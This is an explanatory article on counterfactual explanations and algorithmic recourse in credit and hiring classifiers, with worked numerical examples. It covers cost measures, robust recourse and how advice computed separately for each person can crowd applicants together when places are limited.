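# Counterfactual explanations, algorithmic recourse and overcrowding: what happens when many people follow the same advice

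## Classifiers, rejections and the advice that may follow

Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse are two closely related ways of responding to a person rejected by an automated decision. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her, "We would have accepted you if you had £3,000 more in savings." The statement is counterfactual because it describes a situation that did not occur, in which she had more savings and the bank accepted her. It explains the refusal by naming a change that would have reversed it. If she can save the money and apply again, the statement also serves as advice. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse.

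Lenders, employers and public services use statistical models to make or support decisions about people, so statements like this could reach many applicants. Most methods for producing them consider one person at a time and assume that the decision rule will not change. Researchers have more recently begun to study what happens when many people follow the advice, so far mainly through theory and simulation.

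### How a classifier decides

The bank in the example uses a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on recorded facts about them, called features. In lending, these might include income, savings, outstanding debt and missed payments. Developers usually fit the rule to the records of past borrowers so that it separates, as well as possible, those who repaid from those who did not.

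Many classifiers combine all the features into a single number, called a score. The bank compares this score with a cut-off, the lowest score it accepts. If the woman scores 580 and the cut-off is 600, the bank rejects her, and the £3,000 is the extra savings that would have raised her score by 20 points.

Each applicant can be plotted as a point on a chart, with income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis. A line called the decision boundary separates the accepted applicants from the rejected ones, and it marks the feature values at which the decision flips. The advice given to the woman would move her point straight up to the boundary, since only her savings change. She could also reach it by moving right, with a higher income, or diagonally, with a little more of both.

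Real classifiers use many more than two features, and their boundaries can have odd shapes. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe an applicant in a public credit dataset who was using 99% of her available credit. Their classifier would have approved her at 66%, rejected her at 55%, and approved her again at anything below about 50%. If a lender had told her only to use less of her credit, she could have cut her use to 55% and been refused again.

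### Explanation and advice

Researchers do not always distinguish between counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse. *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms interchangeably, but its example of a message to a rejected borrower illustrates the difference. The lender first states that the application would have succeeded if the borrower had been saving 10% of his monthly income instead of 8%. It then suggests that he spend less for a while. The statement is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how a person's features would have to differ for the decision to be favourable, and usually gives the smallest such difference. The suggestion is algorithmic recourse, which is advice that a rejected person can act on to obtain a favourable decision later.

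An explanation can be correct and still be useless as advice. A bank might have accepted a man had he been ten years younger, but he cannot act on that. Even when people can change a feature, the way they change it matters, because one action can affect several features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, consider an applicant who needs a higher income at a lender that also counts length of employment. If he moves to a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment resets to zero, and he may still fall short. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and a smaller raise than the explanation named may be enough.

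Whoever computes the advice therefore has to assume how hard each change is. The recourse cost is the assumed effort of moving from a person's present features to the advised ones. Advice is valid if the bank accepts the person who follows it.

### Lists of important features

Rejected applicants often receive a list of the features that counted most instead of a counterfactual explanation. American lenders are legally required to give reasons for refusing credit, and they typically send such lists. Barocas and colleagues compare a typical entry, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", with the counterfactual version, "Had you earned $5,000 more". The list entry doesn't specify how much more income the applicant needed. A lender may also leave out the direction, writing "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

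A lender also arrives at the two in different ways. Official American guidance suggests comparing the applicant, feature by feature, with the average of those who only just passed or with the average of all applicants. Neither comparison uses the decision boundary. They identify the features on which the applicant lags furthest behind the average, which may well be features she cannot improve.

Barocas and colleagues treat a list of reasons as a justification of the decision and a counterfactual explanation as guidance for the next attempt. They do not conclude that such lists are inferior. An applicant who hears only about her easiest route to acceptance might never learn which other features weighed heavily against her, and she may have a fair claim to know.

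People can be misled when they treat a list of the features that contributed to a decision as advice on what to change. Cheon and colleagues measured how often this would happen. Lenders commonly build these lists with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular result. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 5,842 credit records from the scoring company FICO and listed the top four features for every rejected applicant. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, the applicant could not have reversed the decision by changing any one of the four features alone.

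Much of this failure is not due to the two methods. Even a perfect list of single features would have failed 59% of the rejected applicants, because 22.2% had no route to acceptance and another 36.8% had to change at least two features together. One change was enough for the other 41%. SHAP listed such a feature for 22.7% of all rejected applicants and LIME for 7.3%. These figures are a best case, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as growing younger, and still counted changes that a particular person could not make.

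### Where the two ideas came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In European debates about automated decisions, many people wanted a right to an explanation, but the models had become too complicated to explain to a layperson. Even the small network they built to predict law students' first-year grades had 941 adjustable numbers. A counterfactual explanation describes how the model's result depends on facts about the person, without explaining the inside of the model. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

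They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the classifier returned a certain result because certain features had certain values, and that it would have returned a different result had those values been different and all the others the same. Ideally the change in values is as small as possible, an idea they took from the "closest possible world" in philosophy. Finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem, and the answer depends on how one measures the size of a change. They also thought that several explanations would often help a person more than one, since she might be unable to make the smallest change.

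Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to serve three purposes. One was to help people understand which facts a decision depended on. Another was to help them contest it. An applicant who knows that her income was decisive can check whether the bank has the right figure, instead of going through everything it holds about her. An explanation can also reveal a more serious problem, such as a prediction that depends on race. Two of the five students in the law school example were black, and for both of them the smallest change that led to an average predicted grade included a change of race. Race may still have influenced a result if the explanation does not mention it, because each explanation shows only some of the features that matter.

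The remaining purpose was to alter future decisions, for instance by showing a rejected borrower whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) dealt only with this purpose. It defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing features that are open to change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu were concerned with human agency, since a person without recourse will keep being refused for as long as the lender keeps the model, and has no influence over a decision that affects her livelihood.

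A rule can be public and easy to understand yet leave a rejected person no way to be accepted. If a lender publishes a rule that rejects everyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, a past defaulter can understand it but can do nothing about it. Ustun and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained nine versions of a model on the records of 30,000 credit-card holders. The versions differed little in accuracy, but only some gave every rejected person a way to be accepted. The researchers traced this difference to a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults.

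They also proposed that lenders send each rejected applicant a flipset, a list of changes that would each be enough to reverse the decision. In their made-up example, a person can cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. They objected that the method of Wachter and colleagues could propose a change that nobody can make, which would leave it unclear whether a feasible one existed. Their own procedure searches only among feasible changes, so finding none proves that the person has no recourse.

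### A fixed cut-off or a fixed number of places

Whether the advice in a flipset works also depends on how the bank sets its cut-off. The bank can fix it in advance, so that everyone who scores 600 or more gets a loan. Driving tests work this way. Everyone who is good enough passes, and one candidate's success doesn't reduce another's chances.

The bank may instead have money for only 100 loans. The number of favourable outcomes, or places, is then limited, and this number is called the capacity. The bank ranks the applicants by score and accepts the top 100, much as a university fills a fixed number of seats. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, define this situation separately because the classifier cannot return a yes or no for one person without considering the other applicants. It returns a score, and the lowest accepted score becomes the cut-off.

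Suppose this last successful applicant has 600 points, and the woman with 580 saves until she has 605. With a fixed cut-off, she gets her loan and nobody else is worse off. With only 100 places, she still gets her loan, but the applicant who ranked 100th drops to 101st and gets no loan. Harm that one person's action does to others is called an externality, and here it arises even though only one person follows the advice.

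The cut-off has also risen slightly, to the score of whoever is now last, though the bank did nothing to raise it. Jabbari (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* that the cut-off can rise because the applicants have changed, even when the scoring model stays the same. The woman cannot tell from the sentence about £3,000 which kind of cut-off she faces.

### From one applicant to thousands

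Both founding papers tied the advice to a model that does not change. Ustun and colleagues defined recourse in terms of a fixed model, and Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals as a guide to future behaviour where models vary little over time or where the decision-maker has "artificially frozen" one for the person concerned. Barocas and colleagues counted the model's stability among the assumptions that people easily overlook. Researchers paid much less attention to how other applicants behave. Altmeyer and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and found that researchers had generally computed advice for single individuals, although in most real uses large groups compete for something scarce.

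This omission matters because following the advice takes time. Fonseca and colleagues imagine a borrower who learns that his credit score is 50 points too low and needs six months to a year to raise it. Meanwhile, other rejected borrowers act on the advice they received, and new applicants arrive. If places are limited, he may gain his 50 points and find that they are no longer enough. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) make the general point in *Your Recourse, My Loss?* that under limited capacity, recommendations computed separately for each person no longer hold independently of one another.

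The advice can also fail without scarcity. A bank with no limit on its loans may still retrain its classifier, fitting it again on newer data that include people who followed the advice, and this can move the decision boundary.

The bank correctly told the woman that, in her own case, she would have got the loan if she had had £3,000 more and everything else had been the same. If the bank sends similar letters to several thousand people and most of them start saving, for how many will the statement still be true when they reapply?

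## How the cheapest change is computed

How many of those letters stay true depends partly on how the bank calculates a figure such as £3,000. For each rejected applicant, it solves an optimisation problem to find the lowest-cost change to her features that would lead the classifier to accept her. The solution depends on how the bank defines cost, which changes it allows, and whether it wants her to become qualified or only to appear so.

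### The basic problem

Let x stand for the applicant's present features, x′ for her features after a change, and c(x, x′) for the recourse cost of getting from one to the other. The problem is then to

minimise c(x, x′) over all feasible x′ that the classifier accepts.

A feasible x′ is one that the applicant could actually reach. Ustun and colleagues require only that the cost be zero when nothing changes and never decrease as the change gets larger. If the classifier accepts no feasible x′, the applicant has no recourse.

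Suppose a lender computes a score of 0.6a + 0.8b from two features, a and b, and accepts anyone who reaches 10. An applicant with 5 of each scores 7, so she needs 3 more points. Suppose also that the cost of a change is the straight-line distance between her old and new positions on a chart of a against b. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the cheapest change raises the two features in proportion to their weights. She adds 1.8 to a and 2.4 to b, which takes her to (6.8, 7.4) and a score of exactly 10, at a cost of 3.

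She could also change one feature alone. Each unit of b adds 0.8 points, so she would need to raise b by 3.75. Each unit of a adds only 0.6 points, so she would need to raise a by 5.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, give the general formula for a score of this kind. The cheapest change is the gap to the cut-off, multiplied by the weights of the features that the person can change and divided by the sum of the squares of those weights. In the example, the squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, so the change is 3 × (0.6, 0.8). If the applicant can change only b, it is 3 × 0.8 / 0.64, or 3.75. Yang and Zhu define the cost as half the squared distance, which leads to the same change but means that an applicant twice as far from the cut-off faces four times the cost. If the changeable features carry little weight, closing even a small gap takes a large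 change, and if they carry none, nothing the applicant can do will close it.

### Finding the change by computer

The formula works for a linear score, in which a unit of each feature always adds the same number of points. Neural networks have no such formula. Wachter and colleagues therefore turned the requirement of acceptance into a penalty and minimised the sum

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

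Here f(x′) is the score after the change, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the old and new features. λ sets how much missing the target score counts relative to distance. The computer minimises the sum by gradient descent, which starts from a trial x′, finds the small adjustment that would reduce the sum fastest, makes it and repeats. Neural networks are trained in the same way, except that training adjusts the network's weights, while this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's features.

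A penalty does not guarantee acceptance. If d is the squared distance in the two-feature example, the minimum at λ = 1 closes only half the gap and leaves the applicant with a score of 8.5. She reaches 9.7 at λ = 9 and 9.97 at λ = 99, and the lender would still refuse her. Wachter and colleagues gradually raise λ until the score is close enough to the target. Most later methods use a similar sum, as Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) explain in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, but they multiply the cost by λ, so a smaller λ gives more weight to acceptance.

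Gradient descent can also get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a cheaper change exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result.

Features that come in whole numbers or categories, such as the number of credit cards a person holds, add another difficulty. If a and b must be whole numbers, the applicant might round (6.8, 7.4) to (7, 7), but her score would then be 9.8 and the lender would refuse her. The cheapest whole-number change is to add 1 to a and 3 to b, which gives a score of exactly 10 at a distance of 3.16.

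For linear scores, Ustun and colleagues find the cheapest change by integer programming, a method for optimising over discrete choices. The developer lists the values each feature may take and computes in advance the cost of switching to each one. A solver then picks at most one new value per feature, so that the score clears the cut-off at the lowest total cost. If a feasible change exists, the solver returns one that is provably the cheapest. This took less than a tenth of a second in their credit-scoring experiments. Developers can also add rules, for instance that a person's level of education may only rise.

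The program builds a flipset, a list of alternative changes, by solving the problem, forbidding the combination of features it just used, and solving it again. For the applicant at (5, 5), the flipset would list a change to both features, a change to b alone and a change to a alone. If the classifier is non-linear, a developer could substitute a linear approximation that is accurate near the applicant. The program may still find useful changes, but it can no longer prove that an applicant has none.

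### How the choice of cost changes the answer

Straight-line distance is one of several common ways to measure effort, and the others lead to different advice for the same applicant and classifier.

| How the lender measures cost | Cheapest change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | a + 1.8 and b + 2.4 | 3 |
| Sum of the two changes | b + 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Larger of the two changes | a + 2.14 and b + 2.14 | 2.14 |
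| Sum of the changes, with each unit of b counted twice | a + 5 | 5 |

When the cost is the sum of the changes to a and b, the advice is to change only b, because b adds more points per unit and splitting the change between them doesn't lower the cost. If the lender treats b as twice as hard to change as a, the advice switches to changing only a.

Wachter and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiment with law students. One student had a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam mark of 18.3, and the network predicted a below-average first year. The researchers asked what would have led to an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, the answer was an exam mark of 20.6 and an impossible grade average of 8.4. This distance counts a one-point change in either feature as equal, although grade averages span a much smaller range than exam marks. When the researchers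 adjusted each feature for how widely it varies among students, the answer became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam mark of 34.1. When they instead added up the changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam mark rose to 34.9.

According to Barocas and colleagues, much of the field has adopted the last of these measures, but they object to scaling features by the data alone. How widely people differ in a feature is not a measure of how hard it is for one of them to change it. Under one lender's data, $5,000 of income might count the same as a year in the job, while under a competitor's data it might take $10,000. The two lenders would give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure reflects the effort involved.

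Ustun and colleagues measure changes by a person's rank in the population. One of their cost functions assigns higher costs to moves near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves the share of people who are ahead, and it has more than six times the cost of moving from the 50th to the 55th. They also use ranks to compare classifiers. When they trained a model without any applicants under 35, the typical rejected young adult had to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

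These measures still assume that a given change is equally hard for everyone who starts from the same place. Some researchers have instead estimated how hard each change is by asking users to compare pairs of changes. To get this right for each applicant, a lender would also have to learn about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues warn that collecting this information to help her would invade her privacy.

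### Further demands on the change

Researchers usually want the advice to meet other conditions besides low cost. Each condition rules out some possible changes, so the cheapest one left costs the same or more.

At a minimum, the computed change must leave alone any feature the person cannot change. If the applicant at (5, 5) cannot change a, her cost rises from 3 to 3.75. If b also cannot exceed 8, she has no recourse, because she would need to raise it to 8.75. Some features can move in only one direction, as when a person can gain a degree but not lose one.

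People also find advice easier to follow if it changes few features. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed features directly, because a count moves in whole steps and has no slope to follow. Developers therefore often minimise the total size of the changes, which tends to leave some features untouched, or they remove unnecessary changes afterwards. *Refining Counterfactual Explanations With Joint-Distribution-Informed Shapley Towards Actionable Minimality* (You, Bian and Cao, 2026) presents a procedure that removes unnecessary changes from the output of any existing method while keeping the advice valid.

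Because the lender does not know which change suits a person best, it may offer several. These can be the different results that Wachter and colleagues got from random starting points. DiCE searches for several changes at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) describes a newer method that builds each change step by step, choosing a feature and then its new value, and draws better combinations more often. Each alternative takes more effort than the easiest change, at least by the lender's measure.

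Finally, the new features should resemble those of a real person. If income and savings nearly always rise together, the classifier has seen few applicants with a low income and very high savings. Altmeyer and colleagues describe methods that avoid such cases by searching in a latent space. A developer first trains a second model to compress each past applicant's record into a few numbers and to rebuild the record from them. The search then adjusts these numbers, and the model converts the result back into ordinary features. If the model has learned the data well, the result will usually look like a plausible applicant, though it may lie further from the person than the nearest point on the boundary. *PAR* (2026) reports a method that gave plausible results people could act on in three public datasets, and ran faster than most of the methods it was compared with.

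In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built a common test for these methods because earlier studies used different data, classifiers and definitions, which made their rankings hard to compare. The test covers 14 methods and 18 datasets. It measures how often the classifier gives the desired result after the change, how far the features move, what fraction of them change, and how likely the new record is under a model of the data. None of these measures depends on how many other applicants receive similar advice.

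### A current method

*FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) trains a network once and then uses it to produce advice for anyone in a single pass, instead of solving a separate problem for each applicant as earlier methods did. Training pairs each rejected person with the ten most similar accepted people, and the network learns how to move from the rejected group to the accepted one. At this stage, the network changes every feature.

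A second network then learns which of these changes to keep. It works like a row of gates, one for each feature, and training rewards it for closing as many as possible while the person is still accepted. A closed gate leaves its feature unchanged, and the developer can lock the gates shut for features such as age. In a last round of training, the first network learns to make smaller changes to the features whose gates are still open.

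Panagiotou and Ntoutsi tested the method on six datasets, including loans, credit-card defaults and two sets of astronomical measurements. It changed 29% of the numerical features, compared with 89% for the best earlier method, and its moves were 70% shorter. Training the method and producing the explanations took under 35 seconds per dataset.

The method is fast, but some of its suggestions may fail because it produces them using a copy that the researchers trained to imitate the real classifier's decisions, without using the classifier itself. A lender would have to run each suggestion through the real classifier before sending it.

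### Flipping the decision or becoming qualified

All the methods so far are designed to change the classifier's decision, but a lender or an employer may want the advice to do more. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines three possible aims, each with its own condition.

A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest x′ that the classifier accepts, as in the basic problem above.

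Causal recourse replaces x′ with an action, written do(a), and takes account of everything the action changes. It is the cheapest action for which

P(the classifier accepts the person | x, do(a)) ≥ t,

where P is a probability given the person's present features and the action, and t is a chosen level such as 0.9.

Improvement-focused causal recourse is the cheapest action for which

P(the person is qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

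A person is qualified if they have the property that the classifier is supposed to predict, such as being able to do a job or repay a loan.

Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse differ most clearly when one feature affects another. In an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires her salary plus five times her balance to reach $225,000, so she is $25,000 short. A counterfactual explanation would tell her to earn $100,000 or to have $30,000 in the bank. But if people like her save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to her balance, which counts for $15,000. Side effects can also work against a person, as when a new job resets the length of employment. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the listed features alone leads, in general,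 to the intended result only if those features do not influence any others.

Causal recourse can still lead people to fool the classifier. König and colleagues imagine a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. In its past data, the people invited to interviews often had a master's degree in software engineering or were self-taught and very active on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their code. A rejected applicant could become a better engineer by taking the degree. She could also install a tool that posts trivial updates to GitHub every day, which would make her look active without improving her skills.

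Both actions may lead the classifier to accept her, so both can meet the conditions for a counterfactual explanation and for causal recourse. Only the degree makes her better qualified. Researchers call a change improvement if it alters what the classifier is meant to predict, and gaming if it alters only the classifier's inputs. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from lending, in which people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. Its model separates each action's effect on the features from its effect on the person's true ability to repay.

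Searching for the lowest-cost change can make gaming more likely, because faking a feature often takes less effort than earning it. Suppose that in the numerical example a measures training and b measures visible online activity. The cheapest change to a single feature is to b, at a cost of 3.75 compared with 5 for a. If online activity does nothing for a person's skill, an improvement-focused method would not recommend changing b. It would recommend enough training to make her qualified, which may be more or less than the 5 units needed for a score of 10.

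König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) introduced this approach in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* and argue that advice should aim at improvement. They describe a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. An infected visitor could suppress a cough with cough drops and be let in. If the hospital guaranteed entry to anyone who followed such advice, it would commit itself to wrong decisions. If it gave no guarantee, visitors might make the effort and still be turned away once the hospital had updated its classifier. Advice that lowers the risk of infection avoids both problems, because any accurate classifier should detect the lower risk. König, Fokkema and colleagues later examined this reasoning through proofs and experiments with retrained classifiers.

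The main difficulty is knowing what causes what. To tailor improvement-focused advice to one person, the developer needs equations that describe how every relevant feature arises from the others. A less precise version uses average effects among similar people. It requires only a diagram of which features influence which, and the assumption that no hidden factor influences several of them. Wachter and colleagues did without causal models because accurate ones are hard to build. They also noted that a person who only wants to check her file for errors does not need one.

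The 2022 paper's argument for improvement applies only to advice, not to explanations that help someone contest a decision. Even for advice, the paper accepts that gaming may be justified when a classifier serves a morally questionable purpose.

### What has to hold for an explanation to work as advice

Barocas and colleagues list several assumptions that people make when they treat an explanation as advice. One is that each change to a feature corresponds to a clear action. This assumption can fail, as in the earlier choice between a new job and a raise, and timing complicates it further. Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of exhausting work, she would do better to wait.

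An explanation also leaves out the features that should not change. A woman who is told to earn more and reduce her debt may change jobs without knowing that the lender counts length of employment. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features she must not change, or advising a somewhat larger change to leave a margin for such accidents.

The lender also assumes that the costs of different changes are comparable and that the decision is separate from the rest of the applicant's life, which the lender knows little about. One applicant may need to leave her job for one with better health insurance, even if that reduces her length of employment. Another may want a raise for many reasons besides the loan and prefer it to an option to which the lender assigns a lower cost.

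One assumption about the classifier is that making more of a recommended change never hurts the applicant. This failed for the applicant whom the classifier would have approved at 66% credit use but not at 55%. Another assumption is that decisions have only two outcomes, when real ones often have more. Advice that leads to an expensive loan may be useless to a borrower who would accept only a low interest rate, and the lender may choose to explain whichever rate brings it the most profit.

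The classifier must also stay the same while the person acts, but a lender may retrain it, for example after a recession or because many people have followed its advice. Most research on protecting advice against a changing classifier deals with external changes, such as new economic conditions or corrected data.

### Robust recourse and its price

Upadhyay and colleagues proposed robust recourse, the first method designed to withstand such changes. It considers a set of classifiers that the lender might plausibly use later, instead of requiring acceptance by today's classifier. The method minimises the same penalised sum as before, but under whichever classifier in the set is least favourable to the person. The computer alternates between finding the classifier most likely to reject the current x′ and adjusting x′ so that this classifier accepts it.

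In the numerical example, suppose each of the two weights could fall by up to 0.05. If both fell by the full amount, the applicant who moved to (6.8, 7.4) would score only 9.29 and be refused. To be safe, she must instead add about 2.23 to a and 3.04 to b, which raises her cost from 3 to about 3.76. If the lender does not change the rule, she ends up about 0.76 points above the cut-off and has made more effort than she needed to.

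The cost of her change depends on which changes in the weights the lender wants to guard against. If the two weights together can fall by no more than 0.05, the cost is only about 3.38. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, found the same pattern with two datasets of loan applicants and small businesses. Their "price of recourse" combines the cost to the person with a penalty for the risk of rejection under the worst classifier in the set. For logistic regression, a common type of linear scoring model, guarding against simultaneous changes in every weight raised this price by 14% to 210% compared with guarding against changes whose total was limited.

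Kyaw and colleagues also developed an algorithm that provably finds the best robust advice for linear models. With the same limit on total change, the method of Upadhyay and colleagues gave advice with a price 21% to 2,500% higher. That method uses gradient descent, which can miss the best answer, so part of the high price came from the search rather than from robustness itself. Upadhyay and colleagues had reported that robustness did not substantially raise costs in their tests, and they proved an upper limit on the extra cost. That upper limit depends on how much the classifier may change, so it guarantees little when large changes are possible.

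In the tests by Kyaw and colleagues, a higher chance of acceptance generally required a more costly change. For linear models, their algorithm could guarantee acceptance by every classifier in the set. For neural networks, none of the methods did so in the strictest tests, even though the advice there cost more. Preparing for larger changes in the classifier also meant altering more features, which made the advice less simple.

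A lender that offers robust advice must decide in advance how much its classifier might change. Upadhyay and colleagues tested their method on changes caused by corrected records, the passage of time and differences between regions. Altmeyer and colleagues call such changes exogenous, because they would have happened even if nobody had followed the advice. When people who followed the advice appear in the lender's new data, the size of the change depends on how many there are and where the advice sent them.

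## Why separate advice sends people to the same place

The smallest change that gets an applicant accepted takes them to the nearest point that the classifier accepts. A bank that uses this method for several thousand rejected applicants gives all of them targets on the edge of the accepted region, and it calculates each target as if no one else will change. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2025), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that people who follow such advice "crowd into the same desirable region", compete with one another there and all end up worse off.

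The argument has four premises:

1. The bank computes each person's advice separately, against the same rule.
2. The cheapest change stops at the decision boundary.
3. Many people act on the advice.
4. The favourable outcome is scarce, or the rule responds to who applies.

If all four premises hold, the advice will fail some of the people who follow it, or harm others. Researchers have supported this conclusion with theory and simulations but not yet with records of real applicants, so how far it applies in practice depends on how well each premise describes actual lenders and borrowers.

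### Separate calculations and many followers

Most methods meet the first premise by design, since they take one person's features and return advice for that person. With a linear score, they can also point everyone in the same direction. In Yang and Zhu's model, the score's weights are proportional to the average features of the selected candidates. Every rejected candidate learns that he should move in the direction of those weights, as far as he can change his features, which in effect means becoming more like the people who already got in.

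Researchers usually assume how many people will act on the advice rather than measure it. Jabbari and Altmeyer and colleagues assume that everyone who gets advice makes exactly the recommended change. Fonseca and colleagues let their simulated applicants ignore the advice, overshoot it or fall short. They also assume that a person who needs 20 more points is more likely to act than one who needs 200. If so, a large share of the people who follow the advice would come from just below the cut-off.

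Some of the harm does not need many followers. In the earlier example of the 100 loans, one person following the advice can push out the last successful applicant, and new applicants with high scores can raise the cut-off even if nobody has followed any advice. Large numbers matter for the narrower claim that advice which would have worked for one person stops working because other people received it too.

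### The same score or the same features

Followers who stop at the boundary may stop at different points on it. The lender in the earlier example accepts anyone for whom 0.6a + 0.8b reaches 10. Suppose three applicants each score 7. One has 5 of each feature, another has 9 of a and 2 of b, and the third has 1 of a and 8 of b. If the lender measures effort by straight-line distance, it tells all three to add 1.8 to a and 2.4 to b. They end up at (6.8, 7.4), (10.8, 4.4) and (2.8, 10.4). Each now scores exactly 10, but their features are as far apart as before.

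Other applicants do converge. Someone at (3.2, 2.6) scores 4 and must add 3.6 to a and 4.8 to b, which takes her to (6.8, 7.4) as well. The advice removes differences in people's distance from the boundary but preserves differences in their position along it. With 20 features instead of two, people can still differ in 19 directions along a straight boundary, so two people who follow the advice may end up with the same score but little else in common.

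Crowding in score is therefore the more general result. In Jabbari's model, scores vary continuously at first, so ties can be ignored. After people follow their advice, a group of them can have exactly the score they were told to reach. If that score becomes the new cut-off, the lender cannot rank them against each other, and the model gives the remaining places to some of them by lottery. Real scores would match less exactly, because some people would overshoot or fall short, as Fonseca and colleagues assume.

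How closely people crowd together in feature space depends on the shape of the boundary. Suppose a lender requires features a and b to each be at least 7. Applicants at (5, 5), (4, 6) and (6, 3) all receive the same target, (7, 7), as does everyone else who falls short on both features. That point is a corner of the accepted region, and it is the nearest acceptable point for a large part of the rejected population. If the accepted region instead surrounds the rejected one, the nearest acceptable points lie in all directions and the advice spreads people out.

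The advice also depends on how the lender measures effort. If the lender adds up the changes in the two features, it would advise all three applicants who scored 7 to raise b by 3.75 and leave a alone. They would finish at different points, but they would all need more of b.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that some people can more easily find a better-paid job while others can pursue further education. A lender that knew its applicants better would therefore give them more varied advice, which would probably send them to different parts of the boundary. If the advice still took them only as far as the boundary, they would all end up with the same score.

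### Few people near the boundary

If past successes and past failures form two distinct clusters, the boundary runs through the gap between them, where there are few people. The smallest change that gets a person across the boundary then leaves them with a combination of features that hardly any earlier applicant had. But where good and bad borrowers resemble one another, the boundary can run through a well-populated area. The same may happen when a lender sets its cut-off at the 100th-ranked applicant.

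In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) warn that classifiers tend to be less reliable in regions with few people, especially near the boundary. A borrower who follows advice into such a region may get the loan and then default. If a thousand people follow her into a region that previously held 20, the lender will have very little experience to judge them by.

Two equally accurate classifiers can also place the boundary differently in relation to the data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) compares models that classify images and texts. On a set of handwritten digits, two models differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in how often a small change reversed the decision. Some of the changes that reversed the decision also ended far from any real examples of the new class. These effect sizes do not carry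 over to loans, but a bank's choice between two equally accurate models may still affect where its advice sends people.

The usual remedy is to penalise unusual feature values. FACE links each past record to similar ones and searches for the shortest route from the applicant to an accepted record, counting steps through sparse areas as longer. The route must end in a well-populated region, at a record the classifier accepts with enough confidence. This makes each target realistic for the person who receives it. But the targets come from a fixed list of past records, and the program searches for each person's route separately. If one record is the easiest to reach for 500 applicants, all 500 will receive it as their target.

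Altmeyer and colleagues tested a penalty that can crowd people even more. They call it gravitational, because it adds a cost for ending up far from a chosen point, such as the average accepted person. For each applicant, the computer minimises

(error in reaching acceptance) + λ₁ · (distance moved) + λ₂ · (distance from the average accepted person).

Suppose both distances are squared, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 3. Ignoring the acceptance term, the change that minimizes the total moves everyone three-quarters of the way to the same average. Applicants at (5, 5) and (9, 2), who start 5 units apart, would end up 1.25 units apart. The researchers designed this penalty to limit how far retraining moves the classifier, and it may do that while moving people closer together.

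All these methods measure how common a set of features is before anyone has moved, so a region that looks comfortably populated when the bank writes its letters may be overcrowded when people reapply. DiCE looks for several different changes per person. Altmeyer and colleagues used it to generate five suggestions for each simulated applicant and picked one at random, expecting this to spread people around the accepted region. But the calculation doesn't account for where other applicants are going, so the variety helps only by chance.

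### When the outcome is not scarce

The argument fails for the driving test, even though its first three premises hold. Thousands of learners may receive the same advice, practise the same manoeuvres and finish exactly on the pass mark. They all get their licences, because examiners do not raise the standard when more people reach it.

Places can also be scarce at one lender even when there are enough overall. Khotanlou and colleagues consider several lenders, each with its own classifier and a limited number of places. Once there are as many places in total as people seeking them, everyone can take their easiest option, provided that each lender has enough places for the people who find it easiest to satisfy. Imagine 100 borrowers and two lenders with 50 places each. If 80 borrowers find the first lender easier to satisfy, separate advice will send all 80 to compete for its 50 places and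 leave 30 places empty at the second.

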